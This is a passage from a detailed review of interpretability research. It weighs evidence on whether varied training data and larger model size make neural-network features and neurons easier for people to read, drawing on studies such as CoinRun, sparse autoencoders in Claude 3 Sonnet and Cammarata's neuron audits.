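In the simplest task, the model reads alternating letters and numbers and has to recall which number followed the final letter when it appeared earlier. After "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. The first head copies the previous token into a new variable at each position, so the position holding "1" also stores "a". At the final "a", the second head attends to a position that stores "a" and copies the number there. The program was right on every test example, and a person can check each rule.

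The researchers then tried seven harder tasks, with sequences of at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and eight for the others:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 100.0% |
| Sort the tokens | 99.8% |
| Reverse the sequence | 99.8% |
| Check one type of bracket | 99.3% |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.1% |
| Count how many tokens share each frequency | 98.4% |
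| List the tokens by frequency | 75.7% |

Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and the accuracy gap widened with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, exceeding 50% in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method. For many tasks, a person can write a perfect program within the constraints, but training doesn't find it.

The programs it finds can be hard to follow. A known solution for sorting needs two layers with one attention head, while the most accurate learned program used three layers with eight heads each. Even a smaller sorting program came to about 300 lines of code, not counting the final classifier's weights. One of its heads checks for a 1 when predicting positions near the start of the output and for a 4 at later positions, and slightly adjusts the prediction if it finds one. Each line is clear, but the program is a collection of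 rules of thumb, and no part of it corresponds to the idea of sorting.

Despite the constraint, the model was competitive with a small standard transformer on real text. In finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, the program had an F1 of 76.1%, compared with 70.5% for the standard model and 66.2% for a baseline that always gave each word its most common label.

The rules are readable, but the concepts they use are not always recognisable. One rule makes a word more likely to be a place if the word before it belongs to a certain group. That group includes "at" and "In", which makes sense, but also "Saturday" and "match". Another group contains "Australia", "France" and "Spain", which is clear enough, while a third contains "German", "television" and "newspaper". The program names each head's result after the head, so the name shows where the variable came from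 but not what it means.

Training grouped words together when that improved predictions, and nothing in the method rewarded groups that a person would recognise. Debugging tools can trace exactly how the program uses a group, but they can't make the group clearer. Weight-sparse models have the same problem, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could not reliably describe most of the surviving connections in them. Friedman and colleagues suggest biasing training toward more interpretable programs, which would require a measure of interpretability that applies to the variables as well as the code.

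## Does more varied training data produce clearer concepts?

One of the programs that Friedman and colleagues trained grouped "German", "television" and "newspaper" together, presumably because that helped with one collection of news articles. Training on more varied text might have separated these words, since an accidental pattern stops helping when the context changes. If that happens generally, ordinary training on varied enough data could produce clear concepts without any change to the architecture.

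In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) propose the diversity hypothesis, which states that a model usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data varies enough at that level. They studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the arrangement of objects varies widely, but their appearance and the rules of the game hardly vary.

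The agent was an image-processing network with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small detectors all over the image. The researchers found readable features mainly in the third layer, where they identified detectors for coins, saws and enemies. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised colour patterns, and later ones contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. This fits the hypothesis, because only the arrangement of objects varied. But the architecture also mattered. With 12 convolutional layers, readable features were spread over several layers and mixed with less readable ones.

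### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on each of seven fixed sets of levels. In each agent's third layer, they chose eight directions that strongly influenced the agent's estimate of success. Most were close to a single channel, the counterpart of a neuron in this kind of network. Two researchers then judged whether each direction consistently picked out the same objects and whether its influence on the estimate made sense. For example, a background object should not affect the estimate.

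| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so these differences weren't visible in their training performance. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one lasts, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. That shortcut works when a piece of scenery always appears at the same distance from the coin, but it fails on new levels, where a saw detector would still work. Varied data therefore favours features that the agent can reuse, which a person is more likely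 to recognise.

Generalisation and interpretability both improved with more training levels, but at different stages, so good generalisation is only a rough sign of interpretable features. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the agents got better at new levels, but their features did not become more interpretable. From 10,000 to 30,000, performance on new levels improved by only about one percentage point, while the share of interpretable features rose by 17.

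The judgements were also noisy. One researcher gave an agent trained on 100 levels a score of 52.5%, and the other gave it 8.75%. Nobody told the judges how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could partly guess from how smoothly its estimate of success rose. They also stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. These flaws may have exaggerated the trend, though noise alone is unlikely to explain one so large. For a given amount of training, an agent with fewer levels replays each one more often, so the experiment doesn't separate variety from repetition. The researchers consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

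Editing the main agent's weights gave the researchers more objective evidence that its labels were right. When they removed the direction for saws, the share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they made the saws invisible to the unedited agent, it lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit had only about 39% of the effect of hiding the saws, so the agent must have had other ways to detect them. Varied training had produced a readable saw detector, but that detector did not contain all of the agent's information about saws.

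### Is variety necessary or sufficient?

The "only if" part of the hypothesis is that features stay unreadable without varied training data. The results from agents trained on few levels support this, but Heap and colleagues found legible SAE units even in untrained transformers. Those units mostly detected single tokens, so the claim has to be limited to features that a model can acquire only through training.

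The "if" part of the hypothesis is that variety is enough to produce clear concepts, though Hilton and colleagues don't mean this strictly, because a feature must also be useful for the task. They tried to make CoinRun more visually varied by randomly generating the appearance of objects and adding noise to the images. When they then adjusted an image until it strongly activated a chosen channel, they still got only clouds of colour. Their explanation is that the agent could still do the task using small patterns of pixels, so variety may matter only if the task requires the model to deal with it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any failure could mean that the task didn't require the model to deal with the variety.

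Data can't be the only factor. In the toy networks Jermyn and colleagues trained, changing the learning rate changed how many neurons were monosemantic, even though the data and the final loss stayed the same.

Language models are harder for the hypothesis to explain, because they learn from extremely varied text and still have many polysemantic neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) examined 50 random neurons in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the model has clear features but stores them as overlapping directions instead of single neurons. CoinRun has only a few kinds of object, so its agent had little need for overlap. Varied text contains many more concepts, most of them rare, and in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues,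 rarity pushed features into superposition. More variety could therefore make the features clearer while making the neurons harder to interpret.

### The same facts in more contexts

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied how the variety of training data affects small transformers, separately from its quantity. They used artificial sequences of 50 tokens, in which two tokens formed a fact, such as a symbol for a country and a symbol for its capital, and the rest were filler. A template determined where the two fact tokens went and which filler tokens tended to follow one another. With 100 facts and ten templates, the researchers varied how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, but kept the total number of appearances roughly constant. They then tested the model on each fact in templates where it had never seen that fact.

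When templates put the facts in different positions, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates recalled it almost perfectly in those templates but did badly in new ones. Longer training did not fix this. When the positions were always the same, low variety only slowed learning. High variety also slowed learning. After about 3,000 training steps, models with an intermediate number of templates per fact did best, and those with the most templates caught up later.

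To test whether the models' internal features were responsible, the researchers retrained only the output layer and froze the rest. A model first trained with one template per fact hardly improved even when its new output layer learned from nine, while a model first trained with nine performed perfectly even when its new output layer learned from only one. Training all of the nine-template model further on one template per fact lowered its performance.

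This is good evidence that varied training data changes what a transformer represents, and that narrow data can later damage useful features. But the researchers measured generalisation, not readability. An output layer can separate a fact from its template even if every neuron responds to both, so features that generalised better were not necessarily easier for a person to understand.

### How common must a concept be?

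Templeton and colleagues found a numerical relationship between how often a concept occurs and whether it gets its own unit in an SAE. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and had Claude describe the five most active units. A person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

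They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The concept frequency at which an SAE became more likely than not to have a unit for a concept was slightly below one divided by the SAE's number of live units.

| SAE units | Dead units | Live units | Approximate frequency for a 50% chance of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
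| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion live units.

The table describes the SAEs, so it doesn't show that the model itself represents only common concepts clearly. All three SAEs analysed the same model, so a concept that appears only in the largest was available to the smaller ones too. An SAE has a limited number of units, and using them for common concepts reduces its average error most. If one concept occurs 100 times as often as another, and a unit would remove the same error each time, using the unit for the common concept reduces the average error by 100 times as much.

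A model can also know about something for which the SAE has no unit. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found units for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Combinations of units might represent the other boroughs, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The SAE's size also affects how finely it divides a concept. One unit for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponded to eleven in the largest.

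A concept's frequency might also affect the model itself. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether it does, because the SAEs' training data closely resembled the model's. Researchers could test this by training an SAE on text in which some concepts are much more common than in the model's pretraining data. If those concepts then got their own units, the SAE's data would be responsible.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tests whether, for a relation such as the one between countries and their capitals, a single linear function can map the model's vector for the subject to the object. In two OLMo models and GPT-J, such a function was more likely to exist if the relation's subjects and objects often appeared together in the pretraining text. Above a certain frequency, a good linear function was very likely even early in training. But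 this is a correlation, and pairs that often appear together probably also appear in more varied sentences, so the result doesn't show whether quantity or variety is responsible.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that more data and computation lead to good internal representations. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if a model handles one concept with separate mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in an image also changes the trees.

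Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one image. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Each neuron has an activation at every pixel, so a person can view its entire behaviour as a picture.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing favourites from sets of 15. A program mutated the chosen networks and sometimes added neurons or connections. After many generations, this produced a network that draws a skull. The researchers copied its architecture, gave the copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two images looked identical, but the networks produced them differently:

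- In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output.
- In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained one, changing a weight distorted the image in ways that made no visual sense.

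The trained network might have clear features along directions that don't line up with its neurons. To test this, Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation in its activations and changed its weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. The difference persisted when they trained networks with only ReLU neurons.

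The cause may be the pursuit of a fixed target, rather than gradient descent in particular. In an earlier study that Kumar and colleagues cite, Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to target Picbreeder images directly. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Picbreeder users had found a symmetric pattern and then a face-like one long before anyone saw a skull, so the final network could build on both.

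The diversity hypothesis predicts much of this result. The trained network had only one image to learn and was given every pixel, so training didn't reward it for representing symmetry. Its situation was a more extreme version of that of the agent trained on 100 levels. The evolved network fits the "only if" part of the hypothesis less well, because it has clear features without any large dataset, although its ancestors did draw many different images.

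### Do large models have the same fault?

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models have fractured representations, partly because of the errors they make. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong each time with chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, an image generator from OpenAI could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. These are only a few examples, and the errors could have other explanations. GPT-3 might have had one adding procedure but misread a number in the sentence about birds. The skull networks also show that identical behaviour can come from very different representations, so behaviour alone is a poor way to diagnose fracture.

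Studies of models' internals provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer that learned the board game Othello from a very large set of games. The model tracked the board with many local rules, including one that applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. That rule is readable, so a fractured model can still be legible. But a person could read many such rules without finding a general rule for how pieces are captured.

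Claude 3 Sonnet shows signs of sharing some concepts across programming languages and splitting others. Templeton and colleagues found an SAE unit that fires on errors in Python, C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Other units for Python code also fired on similar languages such as Java, but not on the more distant Haskell. It is unclear whether that division comes from the model or the SAE, because an SAE can split one concept into several units.

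More data might eventually unify the pieces of the fractured concepts that Kumar and colleagues describe. GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's mistake with birds, and they accept that it may have learned a general procedure, though it may just have learned enough separate cases. They suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions, but leave the experiment to future work. They also argue that new ideas at the edge of human knowledge will always have little data, so fracture could persist there even if it disappears elsewhere.

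*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the problem in causal terms, noting that two networks can agree on all observed data and still respond differently to an intervention. The paper offers a clearer definition but no new evidence about large models. It does suggest what to test. Researchers could change how a model counts apples and check whether its counting of bricks changes in the same way.

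### Separating variety, quantity and order

The evidence that variety produces clearer concepts is stronger than the evidence for quantity or order, but it comes from two incomplete experiments. Hilton and colleagues measured readability, but in a game-playing agent and without holding repetition constant. Behnia and colleagues studied a transformer and held the frequency of facts constant, but they didn't measure readability. The evidence on quantity either describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or can't separate frequency from variety.

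There is also some evidence that the order of training data matters, since training on narrow data after varied data damaged good features. The skull networks are weaker evidence because they differed in more than the order of learning. The evolved network grew from a simpler one, and people chose which images to keep along the way. A fairer comparison would train two identical networks on the same images, one starting with symmetric shapes and faces and the other seeing the images in random order.

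The missing experiment would combine the methods of Hilton and Behnia in a language model. Researchers could write stories in which each of 1,000 concepts appears 1,000 times, and vary only whether it appears in one, 30 or 1,000 kinds of context. They would train several models on each version, and on the same stories in different orders. Judges who don't know which model is which would then score randomly chosen neurons. Varied stories are harder to predict, so researchers would also need to compare models with the same loss.

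The researchers should train both dense models and models with a strict limit on active neurons, such as the Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues. If more varied data makes features clearer but also increases superposition, neurons might become easier to read in the sparse models but not in the dense ones.

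## Are larger models easier or harder to read?

A larger model has more neurons to store concepts in, but it also learns rarer concepts, which may use up the new neurons as fast as designers add them. More varied data also gives a model more concepts to store. If the number of useful concepts were fixed, growth would relieve the crowding that pushes features into superposition, and a large enough model could give each concept its own neuron.

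The collision estimate of Lecomte et al. shows that whether growth helps depends on how quickly the number of features rises with the number of neurons. With a thousand features and ten thousand neurons, about 50 pairs of features share a neuron by chance. Doubling both gives 100 pairs, the same number per feature. Tripling the features while doubling the neurons gives 225, so each feature is more likely to share a neuron. Nobody knows how quickly the number of features rises with the number of neurons in a language model.

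When the data stays the same, wider models seem easier to read. Wider MLP layers raised the automated scores of Korznikov and colleagues' dense story models, and wider weight-sparse models had smaller circuits. But all these models were trained on narrow text, so the extra neurons had few new concepts to learn.

### Early tests across model sizes

The first large comparison of language models suggested that size makes neurons harder to explain. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-3-family models with 98 million to 6.7 billion parameters, then predict the neurons' activations from those descriptions. Average scores fell as the models grew. Neurons in later layers tended to score lower, and larger models have more layers. They warned that the trend might reflect the limits of their method. GPT-4 described patterns in the text up to the point where a neuron fired, but some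 neurons in later layers seemed easier to describe by the word that came next.

Human judges saw less of a trend with model size. In the SoLU study by Elhage and colleagues, the share of interpretable neurons in ordinary models was about the same at 64 layers as at smaller sizes.

For image models, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a much larger human test in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people images that strongly activated a unit and others that hardly activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models and found that neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier from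 2014, and some were harder. The test used only images with extreme activations, so it doesn't show what the units do the rest of the time. The models differed in architecture and training method as well as size.

### A neuron for V shapes

GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, contains the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire dated 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread this neuron and most of the other early evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped produce that evidence. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that made the neuron famous, and started the OpenAI project that led to the study by Bills and colleagues.

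He now describes the neuron as detecting V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both narrow to a point. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames. These cases are better evidence than the cats and cars, because nobody would have expected them from the old description. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate the neuron.

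It is still unclear whether this neuron has one meaning. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that it does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. A plain V-detector would respond as strongly to a folded napkin as to a cat or car, and would not respond to a cat whose face doesn't look pointed. If the neuron responds more to cats and cars than to other pointed things, the V shape explains why the two share a neuron, but reading its activation as "V shape" still misses something. Researchers could settle this with artificial images that vary the shape and the object separately. The neuron is at least not an isolated case, since Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

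Cammarata also rejects the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In that circuit, a car detector connects to a set of dog neurons in the next layer. He and Chris Olah, who led that work, took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. If so, some later neuron should respond to that pattern. Cammarata now says that none does, and that he knows of no other published circuit in which a later neuron recovers a feature this way. This removes one example of superposition, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where the experimenters knew every feature and could see the overlap directly.

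### How a neuron acquires a second meaning

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends from its first pattern to a related one, then from that to another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

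Under superposition, by contrast, a network would put two concepts in one neuron because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere. Many other pairs would have worked as well, so a person has to separate the mixture before making sense of it. A chain of related meanings can, at least in principle, be followed from one to the next without that step.

However, someone looking for a chain can see one in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests the link is that Italy makes all of them. That could be right, but Italy makes many things, and a reader could probably find a common property for a list drawn at random. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, people saw patterns in some sets of random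 sentences even though they had not been encouraged to look for unusual connections.

Some of Cammarata's cases are harder to dismiss. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his account of a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr", and the Bengali also fitted once he translated it. A person can check this explanation, and it could easily have failed.

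### Larger networks with narrower neurons

Cammarata's most direct evidence about size comes from retraining InceptionV1. The original network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He attributes this to the architecture, which he says made the later layers learn badly. When he retrained the network with standard improvements from later models, keeping the number of parameters and the training data the same, he reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

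The crowding argument depends on small and large networks representing the same concepts, so that a small network has to mix them to fit them into fewer neurons. In Cammarata's account, a small network instead uses coarser concepts and a large one finer concepts, and neither needs to mix unrelated ones. Both can be equally readable, though the larger one takes longer to read.

His results are hard to reconcile with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no advantage for newer image models over the original InceptionV1. Differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Their units came from many layers, while his most striking figure is for the last layer only. Their participants had to judge each unit quickly from a few images, and he had far more time and better tools. He also changed one architecture, whereas they compared models that differed in many ways. The obvious next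 step is to run their test on his retrained networks, with participants who don't know which network a unit comes from.

He argues that larger language models are easier to read for two reasons. Their neurons are narrower and so easier to recognise, and each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, as a solved crossword word does for the words that cross it. One of his examples is a neuron for the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive alternative. So larger models may well learn stranger features, as the pessimists predicted, but a strange feature can still be described in terms people understand.

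### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that drew the most attention come from audits of neurons in two language models. In 2023, Bills and colleagues could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using current AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. In Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and promises details in a companion paper.

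It would be a mistake to read these numbers as progress along a single scale:

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that passes | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Sample | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Preliminary audits |
| Judge | GPT-4, through a numerical score | Cammarata, with current AI tools | Goodfire, with current AI tools |
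| Standard | Predicted and real activations correlate above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The change in standard may account for much of the difference. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 tokens, all of them about shipwrecks. GPT-4 describes it as "ships" and predicts equal activation on 300 tokens, including the right 100. The correlation is 0.58, so the neuron fails the 2023 test, although anyone who looked at it would say it has one meaning. A better description could raise the score, and today's models write better descriptions. Researchers could measure how much of the improvement comes from better descriptions by giving the same 500 neurons new ones and scoring them the old way.

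The 70% figure is uncertain mainly because another judge might not have passed the same neurons. Chance in the choice of neurons matters less, since a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points.

The poles need some explanation. In Qwen3-32B a neuron multiplies two numbers,

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where g and u are two sets of input weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second number can be negative, so a neuron can have a large positive activation on some texts and a large negative one on others. Head Topics describes the poles as these two ends. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in one case and subtracts it in the other. A neuron in GPT-2 has in effect only one pole, because its activation never falls below about −0.17.

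Judging the poles separately is reasonable, since Mack and colleagues also found that the positive and negative activations of their features usually represented unrelated concepts, but it makes the standard easier to meet. A neuron that is positive on ships and negative on dates counts as two successes, although it represents two unrelated concepts. If 90% of poles represent a single concept and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons represent a single concept at each pole. The higher figure for Qwen3-32B therefore isn't much evidence that larger models are easier to read than GPT-2 XL, especially as the models also differ in training data and architecture.

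### What one main job leaves out

Several people at OpenAI praised the essay extravagantly, and one thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, were much calmer, according to a post that thezvi quotes. thezvi considers the essay a solid contribution but overstated in some ways, and points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

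Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata thinks the meanings of a neuron with two or three related ones are best treated as belonging together, because the network treats them as similar. That may be a good way to study neurons, but it makes the share of "clean" neurons depend on how closely related two meanings must be to count as one. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning, the share is weak evidence that a short label would predict when a neuron fires.

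Weak activations also make a neuron harder to interpret, because together they can add up to more than the strong ones. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens about the Titanic and 1 on 5,000 other tokens. Its strongest activations are all about the Titanic, but they total 1,000 while the weak ones total 5,000. Describing it as a Titanic neuron would therefore leave five sixths of what it adds to the residual stream unexplained. Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their test for a similar reason.

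Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on how weak the audited activations are, but replies that weak activations mostly bring in related things. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Other activations seemed unrelated only because the auditing tool looked at the preceding text, while the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. In the sets he has examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Those samples are small, however, and the figure refers to strong activations, so it doesn't answer the objection about weak ones. He also says that no single score should carry much weight, and that he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

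Even a complete set of labels might not explain what the model does. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world, but only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many to check by hand. He argues more broadly that an explanation has to cover how neurons connect into circuits. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study that Cammarata also worked on, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, as *Media Monitor* (2026) reports from an article in MIT Technology Review. This doesn't directly contradict the 90%, because a person can know what makes a neuron fire without knowing what the model uses it for. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

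Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", meaning that they often let some information through and keep other information out. Once most neurons have a description, he would study the circuits directly. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE units, which gives this approach some support, though a small circuit can still be hard to understand.

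### What a blind test would involve

Nearly all the disputed judgements come from people who knew they were looking at a real neuron and hoped to find its meaning. A blind test would mix sets of texts from real neurons with decoy sets. Each decoy could take half its texts from one neuron and half from another in the same layer, with matching activation strengths. Judges would look for one main function in each set without knowing which sets were decoys. If they found one in 90% of real neurons but also in 70% of decoys, the standard would be far too loose. If the rate for decoys were only 5%, Nanda's objection would be much weaker.

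The judges would also have to write down each description before a second group tested it. That group would use only the description to predict activations on new texts, sampled evenly across activation strengths. It would also write its own texts to fit the description. A rule set in advance would determine when two meanings count as related.

To learn about the effect of size, researchers would need to repeat the test on a family of models such as Pythia, whose members were trained on the same text in the same order. They would include untrained copies, because Heap and colleagues found legible units even in random networks. Somebody other than Goodfire should run the test, because the company has an interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition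 or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Researchers can also test recursive generalisation without asking anyone what a neuron means, by training a second copy of the network from different random weights. The same groups of concepts should tend to reappear if the network groups them because they are related, but not if it mixes them arbitrarily.

### Superposition and the fall in loss

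Other researchers think larger models perform better because of superposition. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025) on why a model's loss falls so predictably as it grows. They used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network with a setting that controls how much the features can overlap.

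When features overlap little, the network stores the most common ones and drops the rest, so its loss comes from the dropped features and depends on how common they are. For example, if the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i², and the network keeps the first m features, the combined frequency of the dropped features is proportional to about 1/m. Under a different distribution, the loss would fall at a different rate or not follow a power law at all.

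When features overlap strongly, the network keeps all of them, and its errors come from interference. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so a typical overlap is about 0.032 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.022 in 2,000. The squared error halves when the width doubles, almost regardless of how common each feature is, which would explain why models trained on different data show the same pattern.

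Liu and colleagues then looked at the output layers of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had its own direction, and the overlaps shrank with width as predicted. The loss fell with width with an exponent of 0.91, close to the theoretical 1, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the error instead of 50%. Data from DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave an exponent of 0.88. The measured overlaps are better evidence than the exponents, because the case with little overlap can also produce an exponent near 1.

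This can be consistent with Cammarata's claim, because the two claims are about different parts of the model. Liu and colleagues measured directions for tokens in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 50,257 tokens and a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, or about 31 tokens per dimension, so some overlap is unavoidable. Cammarata's claim is that individual neurons don't combine unrelated concepts. A neuron can read one of many overlapping directions and use a negative bias to filter out weak interference from the others, as the outputs of the pentagon network do. The residual stream could therefore be full of superposition while most neurons remained readable.

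Interference that gets past the bias would appear as weak, apparently meaningless activations. If Liu and colleagues are right, these should become weaker as models get wider, because the typical overlap falls in proportion to 1/√m, so quadrupling the width m would halve it. An audit of weak activations across a family of models could test this and show whether size helps where Cammarata has the least evidence.

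### Do models converge as they grow?

If all large models arrived at the same internal representation, researchers would have to work it out only once. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are converging on one. To compare two models, they took each item in a collection, listed the ten items that each model represents most similarly to it (its nearest neighbours), and calculated the share that the two lists had in common. The better a language model was at its task, the more its neighbours for image captions matched an image model's neighbours for the corresponding images. The researchers argue that this happens because text and images come from the same world, and larger models trained on more tasks have fewer good ways to represent it.

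However, the agreement was modest. The highest score between language and image models was about 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. That is well above chance, but the researchers left open whether it counts as strong agreement.

Later tests support part of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues learned to translate one text model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text in both. For some pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones. This would be impossible if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways, but it doesn't show that models become more alike as they get larger.

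In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) questioned whether networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow. They found that some standard measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

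Convergence of this kind would not make neurons readable, because the measures ignore how a representation aligns with individual neurons. Suppose one model represents cats as (1, 0) and cars as (0, 1), while another represents cats as (0.71, 0.71) and cars as (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between cats and cars is the same in both models, so a comparison of neighbours would find perfect agreement. But the first model has one neuron for cats and another for cars, while both neurons in the second model respond to both concepts. Models could also converge on patterns in the data that people have no name for.

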